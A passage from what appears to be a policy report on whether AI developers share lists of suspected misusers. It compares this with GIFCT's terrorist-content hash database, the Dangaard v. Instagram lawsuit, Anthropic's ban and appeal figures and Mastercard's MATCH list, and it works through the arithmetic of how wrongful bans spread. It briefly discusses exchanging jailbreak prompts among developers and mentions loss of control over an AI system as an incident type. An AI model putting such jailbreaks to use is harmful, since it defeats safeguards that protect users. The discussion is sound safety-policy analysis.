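The clause establishes that OpenAI has reserved the right to name a user to a competitor, but not whether it has ever done so. Companies write privacy policies to cover what they might need to do, and OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) already mentioned industry peers almost two years before the FMF agreement.

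Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main body for testing AI models. A company might use these channels to brief officials on a new capability or an emerging threat. The FMF distinguishes this from mandatory incident reporting, in which the law requires a company to notify a regulator, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. The stakes for a suspect are considerably higher when the government receives the information, because the state has powers over people that an AI company lacks.

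Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies. Companies understandably want to keep this information private, and may share less if journalists or competitors can read it. But someone whom a company has wrongly reported has an interest in seeing at least the part about them.

In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. In the text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), the signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems. But in the more detailed passage they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, including between AI companies, and of exploring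 whether a new mechanism would help.

This alert system covers incidents such as a major cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system, and it doesn't call for lists of users. An early sign of harm could turn out to be one customer's behaviour, though, so alerts and user lists might overlap in some cases. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. That weakness offers some reassurance to anyone worried about joint exclusion.

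Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, plans another channel for threat intelligence, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described it as modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. A standards body would be a natural place to agree on common rules for refusals, which is a stronger reason to watch its plans than any exchange of names.

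### What is not public

Someone judging the FMF's arrangement today would have to do so without five pieces of information.

- The text of the agreement. The page in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* links to the announcement, the progress update and the issue brief, but not to the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it contains any duty to act on a tip, or how long members may keep what they receive.

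- The number of entries. The FMF has not disclosed how many jailbreaks, indicators or suspects its members have exchanged. Anthropic publishes its total number of bans and successful appeals, apparently without helping anyone to evade them, so the FMF could probably publish totals as well.

- Whether members name individuals. "Potential threat actors" could mean a foreign intelligence service, a company or a student with a ChatGPT account. The risk to innocent people depends heavily on which of these it is, and nothing the FMF has published settles it.

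- What recipients do with a name. Anthropic, which describes investigating before it bans, counts "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads, so a tip there should start an inquiry. It is unclear whether all the other members do the same, and how often an inquiry clears the person.

- Any route of appeal. The FMF has described no way for someone to learn that a member has shared information about them, or to have it corrected. Its May brief refers to false positives once, in a passage on which events are too minor for formal incident reports, and not in connection with wrongly accused people. Europeans can ask OpenAI for their personal data and for corrections, but it is uncertain whether the answer would reveal a tip to a competitor.

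There are good reasons to keep individual entries confidential. The FMF argues that companies stop sharing once they fear legal liability or losing competitive advantage, and published entries would warn attackers. These are much less convincing as grounds for withholding totals or concealing whether an appeals process exists.

No public evidence shows that AI developers keep a common list of banned users. One could still exist, since the exchange is confidential and its rules would allow members to share at least some suspects. A large list seems unlikely. Meserole wants sharing to focus on "signal rather than volume", and the FMF's May brief warns against burying members in information they can't use. Many of the millions of bans Anthropic alone imposes are presumably for things no other company would want to hear about.

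A short list of serious suspects is easier to imagine, and it would not have to be a single document. If one member circulated fifty names and the other five each added them to their own detection systems, every company could truthfully deny keeping a shared blocklist, but the people named would be in much the same position as if there were one.

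## Deciding what goes into a shared database: lessons from terrorist content

GIFCT's shared database is years older than AI developers' sharing agreement, and unlike the Frontier Model Forum, GIFCT publishes yearly figures on what its members have shared. Its record is probably the best public evidence of what happens when competing companies keep a list together. But the database lists files rather than people, which limits how much of that evidence applies to accounts on AI services.

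### One video's path through the database

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a clip in which a terrorist group celebrates a bombing. The site removes the clip under its own rules and considers sharing it. If the clip fits GIFCT's taxonomy, a published set of criteria covering who made the content and what behaviour it shows, the site computes a hash of the file and uploads it to the database. The site also adds labels, which can record the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour, such as glorifying an attack or recruiting. The database doesn't include the clip itself, or any information about the user who posted it or the platform where it appeared, according to GIFCT's transparency report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025).

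A second member, say a file-hosting service, regularly compares its users' files with the database and finds a match. The service then decides, under its own rules, whether to remove the file at once, send it to a reviewer or leave it alone. A reviewer can look at the file itself because it was uploaded to her own service. She might find that the clip is part of a news report, which her company allows. She can then record in the database that she disagrees with the label or the whole entry, and other participating members can see this.

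GIFCT acknowledges that how a member uses the database depends partly on that member's technical and human resources, which fits Llansó's prediction about small companies.

To join GIFCT, a company must be able to handle user appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. Before it can use the database, it must also complete an information-sharing agreement, and a code of conduct governs its use. Among the companies working towards membership in 2024, four published their first transparency report and four made their first public commitment to the UN's principles on business and human rights. Some might have done this anyway, but access to a useful list is a good incentive. A body for AI developers could easily ask for the same things.

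### Exact and near matches

For exact matches, the database uses hashes such as MD5 and SHA-256. These are quick to compute and take little space to store, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can evade them by saving the file again in a slightly different form. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, describes them as having high precision, meaning that nearly all matches are correct, but low recall, meaning that they miss many copies.

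Perceptual hashes, such as PDQ for images and TMK for videos, are similar for files that look similar. A company measures the distance between two hashes and counts them as a match if the distance is below a threshold. The example below is made up and uses 16-digit hashes, while real ones are much longer.

| File | Hash | Digits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| The listed propaganda image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
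| The same image saved at lower quality | 1011 0010 1010 0101 | 1 |
| The same image with a caption across it | 1001 0110 1010 0101 | 3 |
| A newspaper page that reproduces the image | 1001 0110 1000 0001 | 5 |
| An unrelated holiday photo | 0100 1011 0110 1001 | 9 |

If the company allows up to one difference, it misses the captioned copy. If it allows three, it catches that copy without blocking the newspaper page. At five it also blocks the newspaper page, and at nine it starts blocking holiday photos. A company that fears missing propaganda will choose a high threshold and accept more false positives.

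When a newspaper posts the image unaltered, its hash matches the one in the database exactly, so no matching threshold can exclude it. A hash describes what a file looks like and contains nothing about why someone posted it. Better matching software can reduce false matches, but recognising journalism requires a person or program to look at the surrounding post.

Thorley notes that the precision of perceptual hashes depends on how a company uses them. Two members using the same correct entry could therefore make very different numbers of mistakes. Even with a perfect audit of the database, auditors would not learn how many harmless posts its members remove.

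It is also unclear how safely GIFCT could show the hashes to outsiders. GIFCT states on its website that nobody can reconstruct the original material from a hash, but Thorley mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse some of the algorithms. If so, publishing every hash might spread the propaganda the database is meant to suppress. That would be a sound reason not to post the whole database online, but it doesn't apply to an auditor GIFCT trusts with access.

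### From a UN list to wider categories

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIS. The advantage of this rule was that governments had already decided who was on the list and published the names, so anyone who knew which group had made a video could check whether it qualified.

The rule also left out every terrorist who didn't belong to one of those groups. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live. GIFCT created a separate label for his footage, and that year it also extended the taxonomy to attackers who stream or record their own violence.

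GIFCT now has a procedure for such events, the Incident Response Framework. When an attack has a significant online side, GIFCT can activate the framework, alert its members and, for some types of incident, let them share hashes of the attacker's material. By the end of 2024, eleven attacks had their own labels, including those on a synagogue in Halle and a supermarket in Buffalo, and shootings at a bank in Louisville and a high school in Perry, Iowa. GIFCT describes the category as terrorist or mass violence, so an entry no longer requires evidence that the attacker had a political aim.

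After a 2021 review of its taxonomy, which drew on outside experts and member companies, GIFCT expanded the database again to include attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda in PDF form and web addresses that lead to listed material. It no longer follows any single government's list. Members can now enter an item because of its link to a listed group, the behaviour it shows or the particular attack it comes from.

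These steps fit douek's account of content cartel creep quite well, since each extended an existing system and the first came straight after a massacre. But the narrow starting point was also unfair. GIFCT says it expanded the database partly to counter a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider counter-terrorism field, and a database that listed ISIS videos but not the Christchurch video would have been hard to defend.

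The wider scope does make entries harder to check. An outsider could look up a group on the UN list, but deciding whether a video glorifies terrorism takes judgement. Manifestos are particularly awkward to include because journalists and researchers have good reasons to quote them. In 2016, a proposed database of manifestos would probably have met much more resistance than one of ISIS execution videos.

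GIFCT activated its incident framework seven times in 2024, and four of those activations produced new labels for hashes. In 2025 there were 14 activations, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Serious attacks with an online component may have doubled, but GIFCT also revised the framework in 2025, so the two totals may not be comparable.

### What the database contains

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, an average of between five and six per item. Items presumably have several hashes because members hash altered copies separately and use several algorithms. The number of distinct items is the better measure of how much material members have listed.

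| Distinct items (approximate) | March 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 280,000 | 330,000 |
| Videos | 90,000 | 78,000 |
| PDFs | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 370,000 | 408,000 |

The total number of hashes fell slightly during 2024 because members reviewed their own entries and removed some they no longer needed. GIFCT presented this as an improvement in quality. That emphasis is a welcome change from GIFCT's first transparency report, which douek criticised for highlighting the number of hashes added.

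The mix of content seems to have changed very little. In 2021 douek reported that 72% of the entries were labelled "glorification" of terrorist acts. At the end of 2024, glorification made up 75.94% of the hashes with a behaviour label, or roughly 69% of the whole database, since about 91% of all hashes had such a label. The 2021 and 2024 figures may not have the same base, so the difference between them may not reflect a real change. Graphic violence accounted for another 16.65% of the labelled hashes, recruitment and instruction for 5.27%, and imminent credible threats for 2.14%.

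Glorification is probably the hardest of these categories to apply, because a propaganda film that praises a bomber and a documentary about the film can contain the same frames. The case for acting quickly on another company's word is very strong when a threat is imminent, but only about one labelled hash in fifty belongs to that category. Most of the database therefore depends on judgements about which reasonable reviewers could differ. The amount of glorification in it doesn't show that the entries are wrong, since terrorist groups publish a great deal of material celebrating themselves.

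A count of hashes can be misleading. About 13% of all hashes had a label for a particular attack. Two-fifths of these, or roughly 120,000 hashes, concerned the 2022 murder of one man in Udaipur, India, which his attackers filmed. Another 31% concerned the Christchurch attack. These high numbers probably reflect how often people altered and reposted the footage.

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. It listed 24 names, some of them services of the same company, as connected to the database or in the process of connecting. Another seven members joined in 2025, including TikTok, GitHub, Roblox and Anthropic, which also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership alone doesn't mean that Anthropic checks anything against the hashes, although they could be useful to an AI company whose users upload images and PDFs.

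### Errors, feedback and outside reviews

GIFCT's report for 2024 gave no error rate for the database. The closest substitute is data from a feedback tool that lets members agree or disagree with an entry. At the end of that year, roughly 46,000 hashes, about 2% of the total, had any feedback, and more than two million had none. The vast majority of the feedback was agreement.

The agreement isn't evidence that the other 98% are correct, because members didn't choose at random which hashes to comment on. A reviewer who disagrees may leave the post up without commenting, and one who agrees has even less reason to comment. GIFCT held workshops in 2023 to encourage members to use labels and feedback (GIFCT, 2024), so the low figure can't be put down to neglect of the tool. Providing a way to give feedback is apparently not enough when companies gain little from using it.

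Hashes in the database can be hard to check because GIFCT has no copies of the listed files. The member that submitted a hash may have kept the original, but each company deletes such material after a set period to comply with privacy law. GIFCT describes withdrawing the hash at that point as optional, so some hashes could stay in the database after everyone who could check them has deleted the file. They could then be checked only if someone uploaded a matching copy and a member reviewed it.

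GIFCT gives three other reasons why a member might remove a hash: a periodic review of its own entries, disagreement from another member, or new information about how extremists use the material. In each case a company has to decide to act, and a user whose post was removed has no direct part in the process. If she wins an appeal against a platform that did not submit the hash, that platform can only record its disagreement in the database.

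Outside reviews have dealt mainly with GIFCT's policies and structure. A human rights impact assessment was published in 2021, and GIFCT (2022) described its progress on the recommendations, including a new human rights policy. GIFCT had also taken over management of the database from the member companies, and in 2022 it reviewed a sample of hashes for the first time.

In 2024 GIFCT convened a working group on the database, led by researchers from START, an American research consortium on terrorism. Member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations took part. The group proposed ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT said it would implement recommendations from the group. GIFCT also worked with the consultancy BSR to review the human rights practices of 11 platforms. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up GIFCT's operating board in 2024.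 Members have since elected Discord and Twitch to join the board for 2026, which gives companies outside the founding group some say.

Sampling is the only one of these measures that tests the database's entries. If GIFCT had independent reviewers examine a random sample every year and published the share of entries the reviewers would reject, outsiders would learn more from that figure than from the rest of the governance reforms.

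### Dangaard v. Instagram: an accusation of abuse

A California lawsuit partly tested the fear that someone could use a shared list against a commercial rival. In February 2022, three adult performers, all officers of the same union, sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site where many performers sell their work. The three had promoted competing sites, and they depended on Instagram and other social media to find customers.

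Their complaint, *Dangaard v. Instagram, LLC et al. Class Action Complaint* (2022), describes a sudden loss of traffic after OnlyFans changed owners in October 2018. Performers who had worked with its competitors found that platforms were deleting or hiding their posts, while those who promoted only OnlyFans seemed unaffected. The plaintiffs thought the change was too abrupt and consistent for human moderators to have caused it. They alleged that people at Meta had conspired with OnlyFans to have them marked as terrorists or other dangerous people, and that Meta's systems had then passed hashes of their content to the shared terrorism database, leading other platforms to suppress their posts too.

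An amended complaint alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees, and it included what appeared to be records of bank transfers. Judge William Alsup found the allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, according to Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms*. At that stage a judge takes the factual claims in a complaint as true, so the decision let the plaintiffs look for evidence without establishing that they had any.

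GIFCT was not a defendant. It has answered the general charge by saying that it hashes content and keeps no blacklist of users. So if someone had put a performer's pictures in the database, other platforms might have blocked those pictures, but not everything she posted afterwards. Suppressing her whole account would take a further step, such as a platform penalising users whose files matched.

Meta did have a list of people, an internal blocklist called the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals list, which is separate from GIFCT's database. The plaintiffs' theory depended on both, with the accusation originating in Meta's list and spreading through GIFCT's database.

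The plaintiffs then questioned three Meta executives under oath, who denied taking bribes, and requests to banks produced nothing to support the transfer records. The plaintiffs withdrew the bribery allegation in July 2023. Soon afterwards, the court dismissed the claims against OnlyFans' parent company because it lacked jurisdiction over the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case* (2023). That ruling did not decide whether the accusation against the company was true.

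In a request for judgment without a trial, Meta (2024) argued that it had removed the performers' posts because they linked to pornographic sites, in breach of its rules on sexual solicitation. Several of OnlyFans' competitors showed pornography on their front pages, while OnlyFans did not. If Meta is right, a rule on explicit links could have hit those competitors harder without anyone intending to help OnlyFans.

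A Meta manager also searched the list of dangerous individuals for the three plaintiffs, the competing sites and a random sample of 50 other performers, and found none of them. Another document in the case supposedly named more than 20,000 Instagram users whom Meta had labelled dangerous, but it is very hard to take seriously because it included Taylor Swift, OnlyFans itself and Instagram's own account.

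Meta also had evidence that TikTok had restricted the plaintiffs' posts, although TikTok was not a member of GIFCT at the time. Similar rules about sexual content are therefore a more likely explanation for TikTok's restrictions than a shared database. Someone rejected by several companies in the same month will naturally suspect a common list, but may be wrong.

Meta also offered to hash the plaintiffs' images and compare them with the hashes in GIFCT's database. The plaintiffs had earlier asked the court for this comparison, but they never supplied the images. They also took no testimony from the Meta staff who ran the systems. In March 2024 they asked Judge Alsup to dismiss their own case for lack of jurisdiction. He refused, saying that after so much time and effort he would decide the case on its merits (Alsup, 2024, *Dangaard v. Instagram, LLC*).

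Alsup was also unhappy with Meta, which treated its list as a "living document" and changed it constantly without archiving old versions. He said at a hearing that this appeared to destroy evidence and "sounds nefarious" (Atkins, 2024, *Meta's Policy On Threats List 'Sounds Nefarious,' Judge Says*). By searching the list, Meta could establish only who was on it on the days its manager looked, but the alleged scheme dated from 2018 and 2019. Meta tried to fill this gap by searching its documents for proposals to add the plaintiffs or the competing sites. It found none, but that is weaker evidence than an old copy of the list would have been.

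On 23 September 2024, only weeks before the trial, Alsup gave judgment for Meta. The plaintiffs had "ample opportunity" to find evidence but "failed to find any proof", according to *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans 'Blacklisted' Certain Adult Performers from Social Media*. They also failed to show that Meta knew about their contracts with other sites or that its actions had cost them money. The judge wrote that he had "no choice" but to rule for Meta despite its "questionable recordkeeping".

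The plaintiffs never produced evidence that a blacklist existed, so the case is not an example of one being used against competitors. Meta's failure to keep old versions of its list made the truth harder for either side to prove. The case doesn't show that GIFCT's database is sound either, because the hashes were never compared and the court did not examine how easily a member could enter material that doesn't belong there. So few entries receive a second opinion that a false one could plausibly go unnoticed for some time.

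Meta would have benefited most from dated copies of the list. If its account is accurate, it could have used the copies from 2018 and 2019 to rebut much of the claim, and might have avoided two years of argument. AI developers who exchange the names of suspects will eventually face similar accusations from someone they have all banned. A dated record of what each company sent, received and did would protect an honest developer as well as anyone it had wrongly accused.

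### What carries over to AI developers

GIFCT's methods suit some of what AI developers share, such as jailbreaks. A company that receives a jailbreak can examine it directly, as it could a video, by running the prompt on its own model and checking whether the answer is dangerous. If the prompt turns out to be harmless, the company has lost a few minutes and nobody has been hurt. Published criteria for entry, labels that explain why an item is there and a way to record disagreement would all work for jailbreaks with little change. GIFCT also has a method for finding similar passages of text, which it developed for manifestos in PDF form.

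An accusation against an account is a different kind of entry. Suppose one developer bans a user who seems to be writing phishing emails and passes the user's address to a second developer. The second developer finds that a customer with that address has asked for help with marketing emails, which may or may not be disguised phishing. The conversations that made the first developer suspicious would help settle the question, but they are in its private logs, and it may have no right or desire to share them with a competitor.

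A GIFCT member can judge a listed video for itself because it has the same video as the company that listed it. The second AI developer has only the user's activity on its own service and the first developer's conclusion. Finding nothing suspicious in its own logs doesn't clear the user, who may have behaved differently elsewhere. So even a company that insists on deciding for itself relies partly on the first developer's decision. A "disagree" button would be of limited use, since a reviewer can report what she found in her own company's logs but can't say whether the original accusation was justified.

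GIFCT's answer on privacy does not work for AI developers either. GIFCT can say that its database contains no user data because a hash of a propaganda film does not identify anyone. An AI developer that shares a suspect's email address is sharing user data, since the address is useful to other developers only if it identifies someone.

GIFCT may be heading towards the same difficulty. A working group of investigators from its member companies recommended that members share more than hashes, with guardrails and consultation with human rights experts, according to GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*. Sharing more could help members find people who are preparing new videos, since hashes can only find known ones. But once members exchange suspicions about people, a reviewer who gets a match will no longer have all the information she needs to assess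 it.

The difference grows over time. A propaganda video stays the same for as long as anyone keeps a copy, but the person behind an account or a network address can change. Companies also delete their logs. If a GIFCT member has deleted the original of a listed video, the next matching upload provides another copy to examine. If an AI developer has deleted the conversations that led to a ban, a later match on the same email address does not recover them.

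## Working out how errors spread and what they cost the person listed

A developer that receives an accusation it can't check has to decide how much to trust it. The three worked examples below show how simple arithmetic helps with that decision. Their inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its test catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The test therefore flags 95 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts belongs to an attacker.

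This happens because attackers are rare. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to attackers, the same test would flag 9,500 of them and 990 innocent users, so about nine in ten flags would be right. A developer looking for common fraud can therefore act on a flag with some confidence, but one looking for a handful of government hackers can't. Yet developers have the most reason to warn each other about threats that are rare and serious.

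A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would again flag about 90 of the 95 attackers, but only one of the 1,000 innocent users. Another developer could provide this check by looking at the user's activity on its own service. But if both companies' tests react to the same thing, such as code that exploits a security flaw, a security researcher who sets off one will probably set off the other, so their agreement would add very little.

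### How one mistake becomes five

The second example has five developers and a million innocent people who use all of them. Each developer wrongly bans 1 person in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 5,000 people lose at least one account, and nearly all of them lose only one. The chance that all five developers ban a particular person is one in a quadrillion.

If the developers copy each other's bans automatically, the same 5,000 people, or about 5 in every 1,000, each lose accounts with all five developers instead of one, even though no more people have been mistaken for attackers.

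Most real arrangements would fall between these extremes. If each of the other four developers independently copies a ban with probability 0.5, all four copy it 6% of the time (0.5⁴). At a probability of 0.9, all four copy it 66% of the time.

A person banned by four of the five developers may not be able to get what they need from the fifth, so the table also counts people banned by at least four. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of language models that screen job applicants, similarly counts people as excluded if at least nine models out of ten would probably reject them. The table's percentages are shares of the 5,000 people wrongly banned by at least one developer.

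| Chance that each other developer copies a ban | Banned by all five | Banned by at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically nobody | Practically nobody |
| 0.5 | 310 (6%) | 1,600 (31%) |
| 0.9 | 3,300 (66%) | 4,700 (95%) |
| 1 | 5,000 (100%) | 5,000 (100%) |

These figures assume that the developers decide separately whether to copy. In practice, all of them may act on a tip with an alarming label and none on a vague one. If all of them acted on half of the tips and none acted on the rest, each developer would still copy half, but all five would ban the person 50% of the time instead of 6%. Judging an arrangement therefore requires knowing how often members all act on the same tip, as well as the average rate at which they act on tips.

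### What sharing achieves against an attacker

In the third example, an attacker tries the same five developers one after another, and each has a 50% chance of catching him. Without sharing, he fails only if all five catch him, so he has a 97% chance of getting in somewhere. With perfect sharing, if the first developer catches him, it warns the other four in time to stop him, so his chance of getting in falls to 50%.

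Out of 100 such attackers, perfect sharing keeps out 47 more. With the inputs of the second example, automatic copying also shuts out about 5,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for each additional attacker. If the developers shared only bans that investigators had confirmed, and this cut wrongful bans to 1 in 100,000, sharing would shut out about 50 innocent people, or roughly one for each additional attacker. Some people would accept that ratio to stop an attack on a hospital, though probably not to stop spam.

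The calculation makes sharing look more effective than it is, because attackers change their identities more readily than innocent users do. An attacker expects bans and may have spare email addresses, or a stolen account like the one in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case. Suppose four in five attackers return each time under a new identity that the other developers can't link to the last one. Sharing has no effect on those four, so the overall chance of an attacker getting in rises from 50% to about 88%.

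An innocent user normally keeps the same name, phone number and payment card, so a shared entry continues to match them. Opening an account under another name might get around the entry, but it would also look suspicious. Sharing attackers' techniques instead of their account details would reduce this disadvantage for innocent users.

### Do independent systems reject the same people?

Even if companies don't share information, their errors may not be independent. Most research on this concerns hiring, where many employers rely on the same or similar software, which researchers call "algorithmic monoculture".

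In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions by an algorithm become a moral problem when a system makes uniform judgements across much of a sector, so that the same people lose one opportunity after another. They think arbitrariness alone doesn't usually make a decision wrong. An algorithm can pass the usual tests of fairness between races or sexes and still misjudge the same individuals every time. On this view, a shared wrongful ban is worse than a single company's ban, even if both rest on equally poor evidence.

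Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In experiments with credit and census data, groups of models generally failed more of the same people when trained on identical examples than when trained on separate samples from the same source. Average error rates were almost the same, so a company that checked only its own accuracy would have missed the difference.

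The results were mixed when models shared a base model instead. Among image classifiers, those trained from scratch had the most overlapping failures, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Shared components therefore don't always produce shared errors, so the overlap is worth measuring rather than assuming.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial services from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft fail on the same inputs. It compared three services on each of eleven datasets. On one dataset of spoken digits, the services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many, and the other ten datasets also had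 more joint failures than independent errors would produce.

Some recordings may be harder to understand, which would make the services fail together even if they shared no flaw. Whatever the cause, someone whose voice none of them recognises has no working alternative among them. Improvements to one service also did little for such people. Only 10% of its gains came on items that both of the others had failed, although these made up 27% of the items on which it could have improved.

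Human review isn't guaranteed to fix the problem. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models on images of skin disease and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did. Reviewers at different AI companies who have similar training and read the same worrying tip may also make the same mistakes.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the closest case to a shared record about people. It covers about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played a set of computer games, and pymetrics scored the results with a model for each position. It kept the results for 330 days and reused them when the person applied elsewhere, so poor results from one session could affect several applications.

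Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance predicts. The researchers estimated that people would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. They found no more applicants rejected everywhere than chance predicts in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which did not all use the same vendor.

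In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. Anyone who applied widely enough would therefore eventually have received one. That is less reassuring for AI users, who don't have 25 comparable developers to try.

Companies can also reach the same decision without a common vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and used it to choose applicants for interview. If each firm had independently interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates by any standard, but the gap suggests that different companies' models often rate applicants similarly.

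AI developers use models to detect misuse, so their wrongful bans could overlap in the same way. If so, the second worked example makes a market without sharing look better than it is.

### A defence of uniform decisions

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is exaggerated (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm may change which ten. An applicant ranked second at one firm can even have a better chance at the next, because the person ranked first has already taken a job.

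This argument holds only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if every firm accepts everyone who scores above a set threshold, because different algorithms then give a person more chances to pass. AI accounts are much closer to that case, since a developer has no fixed number of accounts to fill and banning one innocent person doesn't create a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan's defence of shared hiring algorithms therefore gives little support to shared bans.

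Their argument that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct applies better to blocklists. A shared list could have the same advantage over five separate ones, provided somebody outside the companies can inspect it.

Even when one company has the best investigators and makes the fewest mistakes, developers as a group may not make better decisions by copying its bans. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled competing employers and showed that their decisions as a group can get worse when they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm, because several independent judgements contain information that is lost when everyone repeats one of them. The model is about choosing the best applicants, so it doesn't prove that copying bans would make AI developers less accurate, but it is a reason for them to investigate tips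 even from a source they trust.

### What ban and appeal figures reveal

Anthropic's counts of bans, appeals and reversals are the best starting point for replacing the invented inputs with real ones. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The company reported 1.45 million for the same months of 2025, and its latest total, for the first half of 2026, is nearly eight times as high.

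| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Users filed between three and four appeals for every 100 bans in each period, but appeals succeeded about three times as often in 2026 as in late 2025. The totals don't show why. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban, or it may have started banning a different mix of users.

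The figures give only a rough range for wrongful bans. If every reversal in 2026 corrected an error, known errors made up about 0.4% of bans. If users who didn't appeal were innocent at the same rate as appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million bans, or one in ten, were wrongful. The second estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, although reviewers presumably reject some valid appeals.

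Neither percentage measures the same thing as the 0.1% in the worked examples, which is the share of innocent users whom a developer flags or bans. Calculating that share would require the number of innocent users and the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic could estimate the number of wrongful bans by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

A user banned by one company keeps some protection. Anthropic lets banned users log in to their old account to appeal, and those banned under its usage policy can also export their data. Someone whom a second company rejects at registration because of a shared blocklist entry could be worse off. If that company's appeals form also required logging in, they would have no account from which to use it.

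### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

The payments industry already shares a list of customers whom one company has dropped. A business that takes card payments needs an acquirer, a bank or similar company that processes them. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), every acquirer must check the list, a database called MATCH Pro, before it signs up a merchant. An acquirer that drops a merchant must add it to the database within five days if it has reason to believe that one of the grounds listed in the rules applies.

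These grounds include fraud, illegal transactions and insolvency. Some have numerical thresholds. For example, an acquirer must list a merchant for excessive disputed payments if these exceed 1.5% of the merchant's Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. An entry stays in the database for five years.

The rules expressly allow an acquirer to accept a listed merchant, so each acquirer formally decides for itself. But Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH*, a payment company's help page, says that many companies refuse businesses and people on such lists. It doesn't give a rate, so MATCH can't be placed in the table of copying probabilities. Still, acquirers have an incentive to refuse, because one that accepts a listed merchant and loses money will look careless, while one that turns away an honest merchant loses only that merchant's business.

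Mastercard can penalise an acquirer that fails to list a merchant, leaves false data uncorrected, or uses the threat of a listing to collect money over minor matters. Mastercard presumably bans such threats because a listing is damaging enough to make them effective.

The database can also flag the wrong person. Its software treats names that sound alike, such as "Lee", "Li" and "Leigh", as possible matches, and it can search for up to five owners of each business. The acquirer then has to confirm that a match is the right person. Identity theft is one of the grounds for listing, so the name in the database may belong to the victim. Mastercard warns acquirers that the victim may know nothing about it.

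A merchant can find out which acquirer listed it and on what ground, and can ask that acquirer to have the entry removed. The acquirer must answer within 30 days. Entries last five years, and for most grounds Mastercard removes one early only if the acquirer that made it reports that it was a mistake. The main exception is for merchants that were listed for poor data security and have since fixed it.

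### The British construction blacklist

For years, British building firms could check job applicants against secret files kept by a private company, the Consulting Association. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, raided the company's office in 2009. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, reports that the files covered 3,213 workers and that 44 firms held the blacklist. Firms paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each person's details, according to Personnel Today.

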